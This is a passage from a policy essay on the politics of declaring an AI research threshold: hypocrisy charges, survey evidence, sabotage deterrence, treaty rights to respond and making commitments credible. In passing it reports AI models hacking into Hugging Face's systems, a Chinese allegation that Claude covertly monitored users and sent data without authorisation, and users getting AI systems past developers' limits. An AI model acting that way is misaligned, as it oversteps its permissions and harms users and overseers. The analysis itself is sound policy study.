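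Chaudoin and Lim explain this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let π be how likely a listener thought the charge was before hearing it, and let m be how often the listener expects the accuser to be right. In simplified form, the listener's new belief is

πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − m)).

If a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a foreign laboratory has crossed an AI threshold, an accusation from someone the listener expects to be right 75% of the time raises that estimate to about 82%. An accuser expected to be right 40% of the time lowers it to 50%, and one expected to be right 50% of the time leaves it at 60%.

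The results roughly fit. Among people who distrusted the United States but had thought Russia probably guilty, the American accusation lowered belief in Russian guilt by 4.4 points out of 100. Belief barely changed among people with more trust in the United States. The American accusation also lowered average trust in the United States by about 1.5 points, while the court's accusation raised trust in the court by about 1.8.

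The model, however, requires an odd kind of distrust, in which listeners treat an accusation as evidence of innocence. A listener who thinks Washington would accuse Moscow whatever the facts should ignore the accusation. Some of the backlash may therefore be irritation at being lectured, which the formula doesn't include.

Chaudoin and Lim did not test hypocrisy directly. Nobody in their survey read about American misconduct, and people may distrust the US government for other reasons. But the experiment suggests that a state with little credibility could lose support in these countries just by making an accusation, before its rival has said anything about double standards. Chaudoin and Lim recommend that such a state speak through international organisations, which for an AI threshold would mean persuading another body to adopt it.

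### Denials and exceptions

A government accused of crossing a line can also contest the accusation. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) tested three ways of doing this on about 2,800 American adults, using stories about an unnamed foreign government that had apparently invaded a neighbour or imprisoned its opponents. In the invasion story, the government either denied involvement and blamed separatists, called the rules on military force obsolete, or said its action was a justified defence against countries harbouring terrorists.

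The denial reduced support for punishment by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers were spread), and the claim of an exception reduced it more. Calling the rules obsolete did not significantly reduce support. The denial made people less certain that the government was responsible, while the claim of an exception made them less outraged by what it had done. When a United Nations expert body contradicted the government, this cancelled the effect of the denial but only part of the effect of the exception.

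A state accused of automating its AI research could easily give either kind of answer. It could deny the charge by pointing out that a person still supervised every project, or claim an exception because the work was defensive or done under special safeguards. The denial would probably hold up better than it did in the experiment, where the United Nations body in the invasion story could cite physical evidence and eyewitnesses. There may be little physical evidence of whether a person or an AI designed an experiment on a company's servers.

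The leading state could give the same answers when a rival accuses it of hypocrisy. It could tell other countries that its laboratories had not crossed the line, or that the line was never meant for laboratories as careful as its own. It isn't clear that the second answer would work as well here. In Chow and Levin's election story, the American government made a similar claim, that it had better motives, and this did not sway Americans. Perhaps people will excuse a government that asks to be left alone, but expect more from one that asks them to punish someone else.

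### From surveys to an AI threshold

The experiments probably understate the problem for a leading state in one respect. The most effective accusations concerned recent, similar conduct, and an American warning against automated research would invite the accusation that American laboratories were doing the same research that same month. The rival wouldn't need spies to make this accusation, because it could quote Anthropic's own figures. A country is easier to accuse of hypocrisy when its companies report their progress openly.

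But the experiments concerned things that governments had done themselves and that most people already thought were wrong. Voters may not blame a government for company research that it only permits, although they might if it had just threatened another country for permitting the same thing. The public also has no settled view that automated research is wrong. A declaration would be meant to create that view, and it seems harder to persuade people to accept a new rule while one's own companies ignore it.

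Fear, however, could make a charge of hypocrisy less damaging. Punishing a country for abusing refugees mostly protects other people, and a voter can decide that it is somebody else's job. A voter who thought a rival's AI project might soon threaten their own family would probably care less about consistency. None of these experiments put participants in that position, so the 10-point fall in support for sanctions may be too high for AI. The experiments also recorded only how people answered immediately after reading a story, whereas politicians would have weeks to argue about a real case.

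The evidence on governments is thinner. Morse and Pratt repeated their experiment with 285 officials, mostly from foreign and defence ministries, and found broadly the same pattern as among the public. They had contacted about 22,000 people to get this sample, and 56% of the participants were American. Officials from richer countries seemed more open to claims of an exception and officials from poorer countries more open to denials, but the sample was too small to establish either difference. An official's survey answer is also limited evidence of what a cabinet would decide, because trade, alliances and fear of the rival would all affect that decision.

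Sanctions and export controls work much better when other countries cooperate, and a government has to defend them in public. It could instead launch a covert cyberattack on a data centre, which requires neither cooperation nor a public defence. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies partly on covert sabotage, so hypocrisy may weaken that threat less than it weakens the milder measures, which a government would presumably want to try first.

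These effects would probably run in the same direction for AI, but their sizes would probably differ. A state that applied a double standard would lose some support for open, collective action against a rival. It is much less certain that the loss would be enough to make the government restrain its own companies.

### The Yuyuantantian post

Chinese commentators have already made the charge of hypocrisy, before the United States has declared a threshold. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account frequently signals official policy thinking, though a post there is not a government statement. American and Chinese officials expected to hold talks on AI before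 President Xi's state visit to the United States on 24 September. In July, Chinese officials were still trying to find out the agenda, partly to decide whom to send.

The post said that before any "substantive" discussion, the United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, presumably those it wanted for China. The post also argued that the American government should be guarding the security boundaries around AI but had "repeatedly retreated" from them.

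They also accused Anthropic's model Claude of overstepping the limits on user data, monitoring people covertly and transmitting website domains without authorisation. Bloomberg asked Anthropic and the State Department for comment outside American office hours and had not received a response when it published its report.

The writers also complained about who draws the line. They wanted all the participants to jointly draw a clear distinction between real security threats and mere technological competition. They believed the United States was trying to turn its own safety boundaries into default rules for the whole world, and to have China accept an order that American companies had partly defined.

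Washington could resolve one of these complaints without resolving the others. If it bound every American laboratory to a strict limit tomorrow, China could still object that it had no part in choosing the limit. Chow and Levin's results suggest that the allegations about user data would do less to weaken American support for an AI threshold, because monitoring users is a different fault from running dangerous research. The demand for proof about the companies is the one that would hurt a state making a one-sided declaration, because it concerns the conduct that the state wants to forbid.

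In reply, the United States could have cited President Trump's executive order providing for safety evaluations of frontier models and a recent White House meeting with AI companies to discuss the details, both reported in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The White House Convenes the AI Companies* (2026). These steps would answer the charge that Washington was doing nothing, but they would not meet a demand for proof that its rules bind. China would face the same demand and would have to show that its own companies were subject to the rules it was asking about.

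China had its own reasons for taking this line. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Chinese officials worry somebody could use Anthropic's Mythos as a weapon against their country, and that they question why Anthropic denies China access for ordinary purposes. Mythos was Anthropic's most advanced model when the company announced it in April 2026. Dong expresses the same resentment in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay on a Tsinghua University website that treats the cautious release of Mythos as a claim to the moral high ground. A self-interested complaint can still be correct, and the American voters in the experiments paid little attention to who was complaining.

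### When "what about you?" is a fair objection

A charge of hypocrisy can be effective without being fair. The board of the European Society of International Law called comparisons between Russia's record and the West's a "morally corrupt and irrelevant distraction", and a critic's bad behaviour does not make the criticism false. Lieblich thinks the charge is still sometimes relevant, depending on the role the critic is acting in.

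In his example, Jamal sues Nur for breaking a contract, and Nur replies that Jamal recently broke a similar contract with somebody else. Even if true, this doesn't affect whether Nur owes Jamal money. If Jamal were instead a public official who wanted to punish Nur for an offence he also commits, her complaint would have some force, because people exercising public power have a duty to apply the rules fairly, and private people pursuing their own rights mostly do not.

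States can act like private persons or like officials. A government bringing a trade dispute is more like a private person with a contract. It is more like an official when it acts through an institution with public powers, claims to defend the international order, or responds to a wrong that concerns every country. Lieblich adds that a large difference in power between two states can also make their relationship a public one.

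By this test, the reason a state gives for an AI threshold matters again. A state that says a rival would use the technology against it is defending itself, and it can fairly reply that its own research is beside the point. If it says instead that the research endangers every country, it is claiming to act for everyone, so other states may ask why its own laboratories are exempt. The second reason is more likely to win support abroad, but it also exposes the state to the charge of hypocrisy. A very powerful state might face that charge whichever reason it gave.

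Even a relevant objection does not settle the dispute. Lieblich suggests that it may shift the burden of argument to the original accuser without automatically overriding other considerations. The declaring state would have to explain how its own laboratories differ, but the objection would not give the rival permission to go ahead. This seems right for AI, because if a research programme might escape human control, a warning about it is worth heeding even when the state giving the warning is hypocritical.

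Courts have occasionally taken charges of hypocrisy into account. At Nuremberg, Admiral Karl Dönitz answered a charge of unrestricted submarine warfare by showing that the Allies had fought the same way, and the tribunal did not base his sentence on that conduct. One judge had feared that punishing him for it would make the court "look like fools".

### The case for a double standard

A charge of hypocrisy assumes that the two cases are alike. The best defence of a one-sided declaration is that they differ, because the danger of a powerful AI system depends on the political system that controls it. On this view, the same experiment can create quite different dangers in two countries' laboratories. A government that faces courts, elections and a free press has fewer opportunities to use AI for repression at home or conquest abroad, and citizens can remove the government if it tries. A one-party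 state has weaker checks of this kind. The same reasoning explains why few people think it hypocritical to let police carry guns but forbid burglars to do so.

This is a serious argument, and it might be sufficient if misuse by governments were the only danger. Foreign publics would still be hard to persuade, because they would have to accept the declarer's opinion of its own institutions, and the people whom Chaudoin and Lim surveyed did not take even an American accusation against Russia at face value. The checks also have to work on AI, and elections restrain a government's use of AI only if the government cannot use AI to escape them.

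More seriously, this argument, like any other about a rival's intentions, does not cover accidents or loss of control. The models that hacked into Hugging Face's systems belonged to an American company.

A defender could answer that open societies are better at catching mistakes, because employees can speak to journalists, victims can sue and legislators can hold hearings. This is probably partly true. But the argument depends on how well a country oversees its laboratories, and a country with free elections can still oversee them badly. A state that declares a threshold and relies on this argument has to show what its oversight consists of, which is close to the proof Yuyuantantian demanded.

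## How a rival can turn the declared line against the declarer's laboratories

A government that crosses its own declared threshold will find it harder to win support for punishing other states that do the same, and may also find it harder to object when they punish it. If it has said that fully automated AI research justifies a hostile response, a rival can use the same argument to justify a hostile response to its laboratories when they do that research.

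Suppose the leading state declares the line and one of its own companies, which was already closest to it, crosses it first. The rival imposes sanctions on the company, or investigators trace an act of sabotage to the rival's agents. When the leading state protests, the rival cites the declaration. Governments that endorsed it would have to explain why the rule applied to one country and not the other, while those that had stayed silent about it would have an excuse not to comment on the rival's actions either.

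Private researchers have already published an argument that a rival could use. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state is engineering the next generation autonomously, "disruption would clearly be warranted". They also argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. Their essay does not commit any government to this position. But if an American president said the same, a Chinese official could simply apply the argument to the United States, which is the rival state for Beijing. The essay quotes the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, as evidence that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion.

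If the declarer says that it objects to the rival's aggression, it can answer a charge of hypocrisy fairly well, but it cannot stop the rival from giving the same reason in return. Hendrycks and Khoja note that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. If a state may stop any project that it has good reason to fear, each state will decide for itself which projects those are.

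The reaction of third states matters because present norms protect the leading state's laboratories. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that governments regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. A state that suffered such an attack today could expect a lot of sympathy. A threshold declaration is meant to make some AI development look less legitimate. If it succeeds, the declarer's companies lose part of their protection as well. If it fails, neither the declarer nor a rival who quotes the declaration gains much.

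A rival may look for this kind of advantage from the start. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". At talks in Switzerland in 2024, according to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan's remark is an American view of Chinese thinking, but if he is right, Beijing would have little inclination to respect an American line and would be fairly likely to look for a way to use it to its advantage.

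### A month-by-month illustration

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading state says it will not tolerate a laboratory in which AI leads half of the research, meaning that AI completes most of each task while a person supervises. The leading state's firms cross this line in month 0, and the rival's firms cross it in month 4.

For those four months, only the declarer has crossed the line it declared. The rival can demand a response to the declarer's laboratories without inviting one against its own. From month 4, other states could fairly criticise both. The rival would not have broken its word, because it never promised to respect the line, but it could no longer claim to be the only state in danger.

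If the rival follows the same path a fixed number of months behind, the declarer is the only one in breach for that many months. The rival would hardly have time to prepare a complaint if the lead were one month, but would have more than a year if it were fourteen. Raising or lowering the line would change only when this period began.

The height of the line also affects the length of the period if the two states progress at different speeds. Suppose AI leads 50% of the research at the leading laboratory in month 0, and this share rises by 5 percentage points a month. The rival's share starts at 34% and rises by 4 points a month.

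| Share of research led by AI at the line | Leading state crosses | Rival crosses | Months in which only the leading state is over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Month −4 | Month −1 | 3 |
| 50% | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 |
| 70% | Month 4 | Month 9 | 5 |
| 90% | Month 8 | Month 14 | 6 |

In this example, the leading state is alone above a line at h% for (h + 30)/20 months, so a higher line exposes it for longer. If the rival is catching up, a higher line shortens the exposure. A rival that starts at 26% and gains 6 points a month also crosses the 50% line in month 4, but it crosses the 90% line less than three months after the leading state.

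A low line has a different disadvantage. If the declarer set the line at 30% in month −2, the leading laboratory would already be at 40%, so the declarer would be in breach immediately. The rival in the table would be in breach a month later.

The same number of months can also contain very different amounts of progress. At the tenfold speed-up in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration of a recursion, the leading state would make five years of ordinary progress in six months. A rival that expected this would probably not wait for its own laboratories to catch up. The speed-up would presumably be much smaller when AI leads only half of the research and people supervise all of it. A higher line therefore gives the declarer's companies more time before they cross it, but crossing it would probably alarm the rival more.

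All of this assumes that the leading state declares the line. If the trailing state had declared the same 50% line, only its rival would have been over it until month 4, so nobody could have used the declaration against the trailing state before then.

### What each side can see

A rival can use a breach only once it knows about it. Let L be the declarer's lead over the rival, d the rival's delay in learning that the declarer's laboratories have crossed the line, and r the declarer's delay in learning the same about the rival's laboratories, all in months. The declarer appears to be the only state in breach for L + r − d months.

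Suppose that, in the 50% example, the leading company publishes its figures after one month, while the rival's companies publish nothing and the declarer's spies need six months to discover their breach. The rival can prove the declarer's breach from month 1, but the declarer can't prove the rival's until month 10. The declarer therefore appears to be alone in breach for nine months, when it was actually alone for only four.

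American companies already publish some of the evidence a rival would need, in Anthropic's index of AI-led research and in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The declarer would have no equivalent document about a secretive competitor, so it would have to reveal some of its intelligence or ask other governments to take its word.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction requires states to watch each other more closely than they can. Chips, computing power and data centres are natural things to monitor, but new algorithms and architectures may matter just as much. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies had on comparable models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations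 said they were surprised. A line about who leads the research seems even harder to monitor from outside than progress in general.

Arnold thinks China may have the easier task at the moment. At least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, which is a lot for any intelligence service to cover, but their security is lax. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, because the leading companies have close ties to the government and the state faces few restrictions on surveillance at home. The United States has one advantage, since leading Chinese companies increasingly release open models that anyone can examine. The advantage is small for this particular line, because someone examining a finished model can learn what it can do but not how much of the work behind it AI led.

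A published figure can also clear a company, which gives a declarer a reason to let its companies keep publishing. If a rival accused Anthropic of starting a recursion, the United States could cite the company's statement that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous. Beijing might not believe the statement, but without it Beijing would have to guess. In Arnold's example of a bad guess, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing programme, mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence and begin sabotage. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, so a sudden silence from American companies could look like concealment.

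A planned channel between the two governments might reduce the difference in visibility a little. After their summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a way to communicate about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need to make their major companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Experts gave VOA examples such as an AI agent breaking into websites or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. From reports of such incidents, each government would learn little about how much of a company's research is led by AI.

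### The 2015 theft of American personnel records

A state may decide not to condemn a rival because it foresees that others could use its words against it. The United States faced this choice in 2015, after hackers stole records on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that handles federal employment. The records included security clearance files and the names of employees' relatives and friends.

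According to *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, a Washington Post story republished by SBS, American officials said privately that forensic evidence left little doubt that China was responsible for the theft. The Obama administration still decided not to accuse China publicly. The main reason officials gave was that an accusation might reveal how the United States gathered intelligence, but they also regarded the theft as ordinary espionage of a kind that American agencies would carry out themselves. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that in China's place he would have done it "in a heartbeat".

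One official explained why criminal charges were unlikely by asking whether China would respond by indicting NSA staff. The United States could have brought the charges, but it had to consider what would happen if China did the same.

James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, was unusually open about the parallel. WFDD, a public radio station, reported that he told a conference in June that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and that the United States would not hesitate to do the same. According to The District Sentinel, he also described the theft to members of Congress as passive intelligence collection, "just as we do". At a U.S. Senate hearing that September, senators asked why the government did not retaliate for the theft of fighter designs, and he cited the saying that people in glass houses shouldn't throw rocks. Senator John McCain called this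 "astounding". A government that doesn't retaliate because it does the same thing itself may look more consistent abroad, but it may also look weak at home.

It may also encourage more spying. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, told the Post that the United States was in effect allowing far more spying than in the Cold War, with fewer consequences.

The government was much firmer about commercial espionage, which American spy agencies were supposed to avoid. In 2014 it had charged five Chinese military officers over the alleged hacking of companies such as U.S. Steel. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi reached an agreement against cyber theft for commercial advantage, a limit the United States considered itself to be meeting already. Clapper told the Senate he did not believe the agreement stopped the two countries spying on each other.

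A leading state could try to do the same with AI by choosing a line that its own laboratories were not going to approach. This would be hard with automated research, because automating research is a step towards more advanced AI, and the leading state will usually be the closest to taking it.

The episode is only moderate evidence about AI thresholds. The administration might have kept quiet just to protect intelligence sources, even if the United States had never spied on anybody. The silence also didn't last. The reference list in *Office of Personnel Management data breach (2015)*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, includes a 2018 report that John Bolton, then national security adviser, had confirmed China's responsibility. And some of the American caution was about a reply that China had not yet made. When Clapper named China as the leading suspect in June 2015, the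 Chinese foreign ministry did not point to American spying, at least in the remarks quoted by Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. intelligence chief*. Its spokesman said it was strange to blame China while the investigation was still going on, and called this "absurd logic".

### Law and fear

Quoting the declaration would not make a rival's attack on the declarer's laboratories lawful. The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Its main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council under Chapter VII and self-defence under Article 51 if an armed attack occurs. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so neither is likely to obtain authority to attack the other. Some governments and lawyers think self-defence also covers an attack that is about to happen, but it would be hard to argue that a research programme is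 an imminent armed attack.

A state cannot create an exception to the UN Charter's ban on force by declaring one, and it does not consent to being attacked by threatening to attack others. If its declaration threatened military force, the declaration might have been unlawful. Quoting the declaration back is therefore most useful to a rival that wants to impose sanctions or restrict trade, because the law gives states more freedom to do so.

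A rival that is frightened enough may also act without quoting the declared line. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney considers whether China would stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if the United States did so. If China did expect that, he gives about a 60% chance that it would take hostile action that delayed American AI development by at least six months. If it did, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

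Multiplying the first two figures gives a 42% chance that China would see the danger and act on it effectively. Including the third gives Delaney's overall estimate of about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but his reasons help identify where a declaration would matter.

The main reason he gives for China to act is that it would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty afterwards, and that distrust would not depend on an American declaration. His reasons for doubting that China would act include its fear of escalation, its hope of catching up, the lack of a clear line, and how far physical attacks on civilian AI projects are outside normal conduct. A declared line would weaken the last two. If it raised the chance of action from 60% to 70%, which is only a guess, the overall estimate would rise from about 25% to 29%. That effect would be modest compared with that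 of China's fear for its sovereignty.

The declaration might have more influence on the fear itself. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might pay too little attention until the United States had already succeeded. If Washington announced that fully automated research was dangerous enough to justify stopping it abroad, those sceptics would have a good reason to look again at what American companies were doing. Washington would be helping to persuade China that American laboratories were a threat.

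A declaration could also make it easier for the United States to give way. Delaney suggests that an American government could back down under Chinese pressure without admitting it, by saying that it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. That explanation would be more convincing if the government had already called the research dangerous to everyone. The line would then bind the declarer, but only because the rival had applied pressure and the declarer had an excuse to yield.

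### A right to respond that both sides accept

Scher and colleagues avoid much of this ambiguity in their draft treaty by giving every member the same right to respond. If credible evidence shows that any state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, Article XII allows a member to take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions" to stop it. These could be a cyber operation, the seizure of chips or, at the extreme, a military strike on AI hardware.

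Unlike a one-sided declaration, the article also limits the state that acts. Except in an emergency, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. A state that goes further must explain publicly what it is targeting, why, and what would make it stop. It may not use the danger as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The other members agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions, and an executive council reviews each one afterwards.

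Agreements of this kind often leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think the threat is essential to compliance and because a written rule can also guard against abuse. Compared with a declaration of its own, such a rule gives a leading state some protection from a rival that uses the state's words as an excuse for a wider attack, but the state can no longer say that the rule was meant only for others.

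The safeguards would depend heavily on the United States and China, the two states most likely to be in dispute, because they would be the council's only initial members. The state that acted and the state it acted against might therefore have to judge the action together, after the damage was done. The standard of "credible evidence" that somebody intends to build superintelligence also leaves plenty of room for the kind of mistake that worries Arnold.

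The draft claims that Article 51 may permit pre-emptive action because superintelligence would quickly threaten every state. That is a broad reading of the Charter, which prevails over any conflicting treaty. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. These are good evidence that states sometimes act this way, but not that the law allows it. The treaty could still matter politically, since a member that had agreed to its terms could hardly call such action an outrage.

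A state that left the treaty could still face action from the remaining members. Under Article XV, it must give twelve months' notice and spend that time removing or disabling its large clusters of AI chips under supervision. After it left, the remaining members could take Protective Actions against it if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence. By joining, the United States or China would accept that the other might disable its companies' data centres if it failed to stop those companies itself.

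## Whether a government can hold itself and its companies to the line

A government that would rather stop its own companies than have a foreign saboteur do it has to persuade its rivals that it will. They have reason to doubt this even if the government is sincere today, because crossing the line may look much more attractive in two years and private companies do most of the research.

### Tying hands

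*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a commitment believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, usually because their own public would punish them. Or they can sink costs by spending money upfront that they can't recover whatever they do later, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

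A one-sided declaration commits a government only in how it responds to its rival. A symmetric or conditional declaration also commits it to restrain its own laboratories, but that promise holds only if the government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by crossing the line.

Suppose that, on a scale covering everything it cares about, a government would lose 100 points by breaking a symmetric declaration and gain 20 by letting its laboratories cross the line. It keeps its promise. If the gain then doubles every six months, it reaches 80 after a year and passes 100 in the fourteenth month, when the promise stops being credible even though its wording has not changed. If there is only an even chance that anyone would discover a breach, the expected loss is 50 points and the promise stays credible for about eight months.

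The numbers are invented. Both sides of the comparison are hard to estimate, but researchers have tried to measure what leaders lose by going back on their word.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence. He gave American adults an invented story in which one country invaded another. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other he threatened to push the invaders back with the American military, then did nothing. The victim's fate was the same in both versions. About half the participants disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, and about a third disapproved of the one who stayed out from the start, a gap of 16 percentage points. Tomz found this added disapproval across a wide range of conditions, and it grew as the president escalated further before backing down.

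Losing 16 points would worry any president, but the effect on a decision depends on the alternative. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, by Trager, points out that Tomz did not compare the support a president loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war. A president who expects to lose more support by fighting will still back down. Similarly, a president who expected to lose 16 points by letting American laboratories cross an AI threshold might expect to lose more if those laboratories waited and a Chinese one took the lead.

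The size of the penalty also depends on what voters already think. Chaudoin (2012) tested how people react when their leader breaks a trade agreement. Those with a stated view on free trade, for or against, reacted little, and only those without an opinion cared much. Most voters probably have no firm view on automated AI research, so a broken promise might hurt a president more now than it would after the parties had taken sides. Bearce and Cook (2015) describe the experiments on audience costs, including those of Tomz and Chaudoin, as having "somewhat mixed results".

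Tomz's main comparison also involved a broken threat, whereas a state that lets its laboratories cross its own line has broken a promise to hold back. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that voters who value consistency should punish a leader for breaking either. This seems reasonable, and a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, cited in Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. An AI threshold would usually be such a promise, although voters who feared the research might regard it as a promise to them as well.

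### When the gain outgrows the cost

Patell and Guest study a promise about how AI is used. In their scenario, the United States acquires AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against any other country indefinitely. It promises not to "trample" other countries, that is, not to use this advantage to threaten their survival. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but they think a rival who feared it might go to war to prevent it. Their paper doesn't cover promises not to develop the technology, but much of their reasoning still applies to a declared threshold, sometimes with less force.

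The model has two states. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A makes a promise and loses *m* if it breaks it. State B then decides whether to attack immediately. If B attacks, each side loses *c*. If B waits, A acquires the decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive A would gain *V* by using it but lose *m* for breaking its promise, so it holds back only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. A restrained A has nothing to gain, so it holds back whatever the size of *m*.

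When *m* is large enough, both kinds of state make the promise and B leaves them alone. B still doesn't know which kind it faces, because an aggressive state would make the same promise to avoid being attacked. B can relax only because a state would lose too much by breaking the promise. In the basic model, B can never tell the two kinds apart by their promises. Patell and Guest find an exception if the aggressive state is so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused.

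But *V* could be enormous, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Other governments normally enforce promises by refusing to cooperate next time, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but that it would probably be too weak to make the promise credible by itself.

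A promise not to build would be tested earlier, when a laboratory is ready to hand its research over to AI systems. At that point its government still needs allies, trade and imported chips, so other states can still punish it. A declared threshold therefore avoids the worst of the power shift problem, but not all of it, because a government deciding whether to cross would consider the power it hoped to have afterwards. If it expected an intelligence recursion to put it beyond punishment within a year, a threat of ten years of sanctions would deter it about as much as a threat of one year.

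Patell and Guest's second difficulty is type shift. In standard models of signalling, a state's character stays the same, but new leaders take office and existing ones change their minds, perhaps because power has made them more ambitious. American AI policy already gives rivals some reason to worry about this. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on its first day in office and consistently resisted proposals that might slow the industry. Then, in June 2026, after models appeared that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, it asked developers to show the government their most capable models before release. A rival could reasonably conclude that American policy may change even under the same president.

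That uncertainty can sometimes help. In Patell and Guest's model, B loses *c* by attacking and something worse if A tramples it. If being trampled would be four times as bad as a war, B should wait if it thinks the chance of that is below 25%. A promise that lowered B's estimate from 30% to 20% would prevent the war, even though B still didn't trust A. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is much more feasible if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would want to abuse it.

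### Stronger ways to bind a state

Spending money in advance does not show that a government will hold to its threshold. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state has more reason than a restrained one to pay to look harmless, because it expects to profit later. A government could open an expensive inspection agency for its AI companies and still plan to close it. The agency might still help if its staff would notice a breach and tell somebody.

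Patell and Guest are more hopeful about having a state give up something valuable that it gets back only if it behaves well. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest admit that this lies far outside normal security policy, that nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and that a sufficiently powerful United States might simply take them back. The idea seems slightly better suited to a promise not to build than to a promise not to trample, because automated research needs chips, and losing them would also reduce the state's ability to do that research.

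Their strongest proposal is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the promise very difficult or impossible to break later. A country might build only AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or that have them but always refuse to help trample another country. If rivals could be certain of this, they would not have to weigh what the country would lose by breaking its promise against what it would gain.

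Nobody can yet provide that certainty. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. A rival would have to verify that the known systems had the promised limits and that no secret data centre held systems without them. A system that refused to design a weapon might still contribute to science that made the weapon possible. It might also help to build a successor without the limits, so the guarantee would have to carry over to each new generation. Patell and Guest warn that locking in an AI's behaviour for generations could make mistakes harder to correct and preserve bad principles as easily as good ones.

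A ban on fully automated research would avoid part of the succession problem, because people would still help design each new system and could check it. Verification would be no easier, since the rival would also have to find out whether people or AI systems were doing the research. Patell and Guest discuss chips with built-in limits on what they can run, but the people developing the idea think the technology might need several more years.

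For the near future, Patell and Guest recommend combining several weaker measures, such as regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. Congress could have a similar role in setting an AI threshold. A rival might reasonably find a threshold written into law more reassuring than one declared by a president alone, because a later president would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law or openly break it, whereas a president could withdraw a declaration without Congress.

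### Whose laboratories are they?

Even a government that never wanted to cross the line might fail to stop a company from crossing it. Whether the state would be answerable for this depends partly on the law and partly on what its rivals believe.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's. It does if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice has applied the control test strictly. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), it found that financing, training and equipping the contra rebels did not by itself make the United States responsible for everything they did. By that standard, a defence contract would not by itself make an AI company's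 conduct the state's.

A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and, once Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation, for the occupation itself. A government that had promised not to "permit" automated research would be in a similar position if it knew a company was doing the research and did nothing. Without such a promise, or some other duty to prevent the research, it would be much harder to show that the state had breached an obligation.

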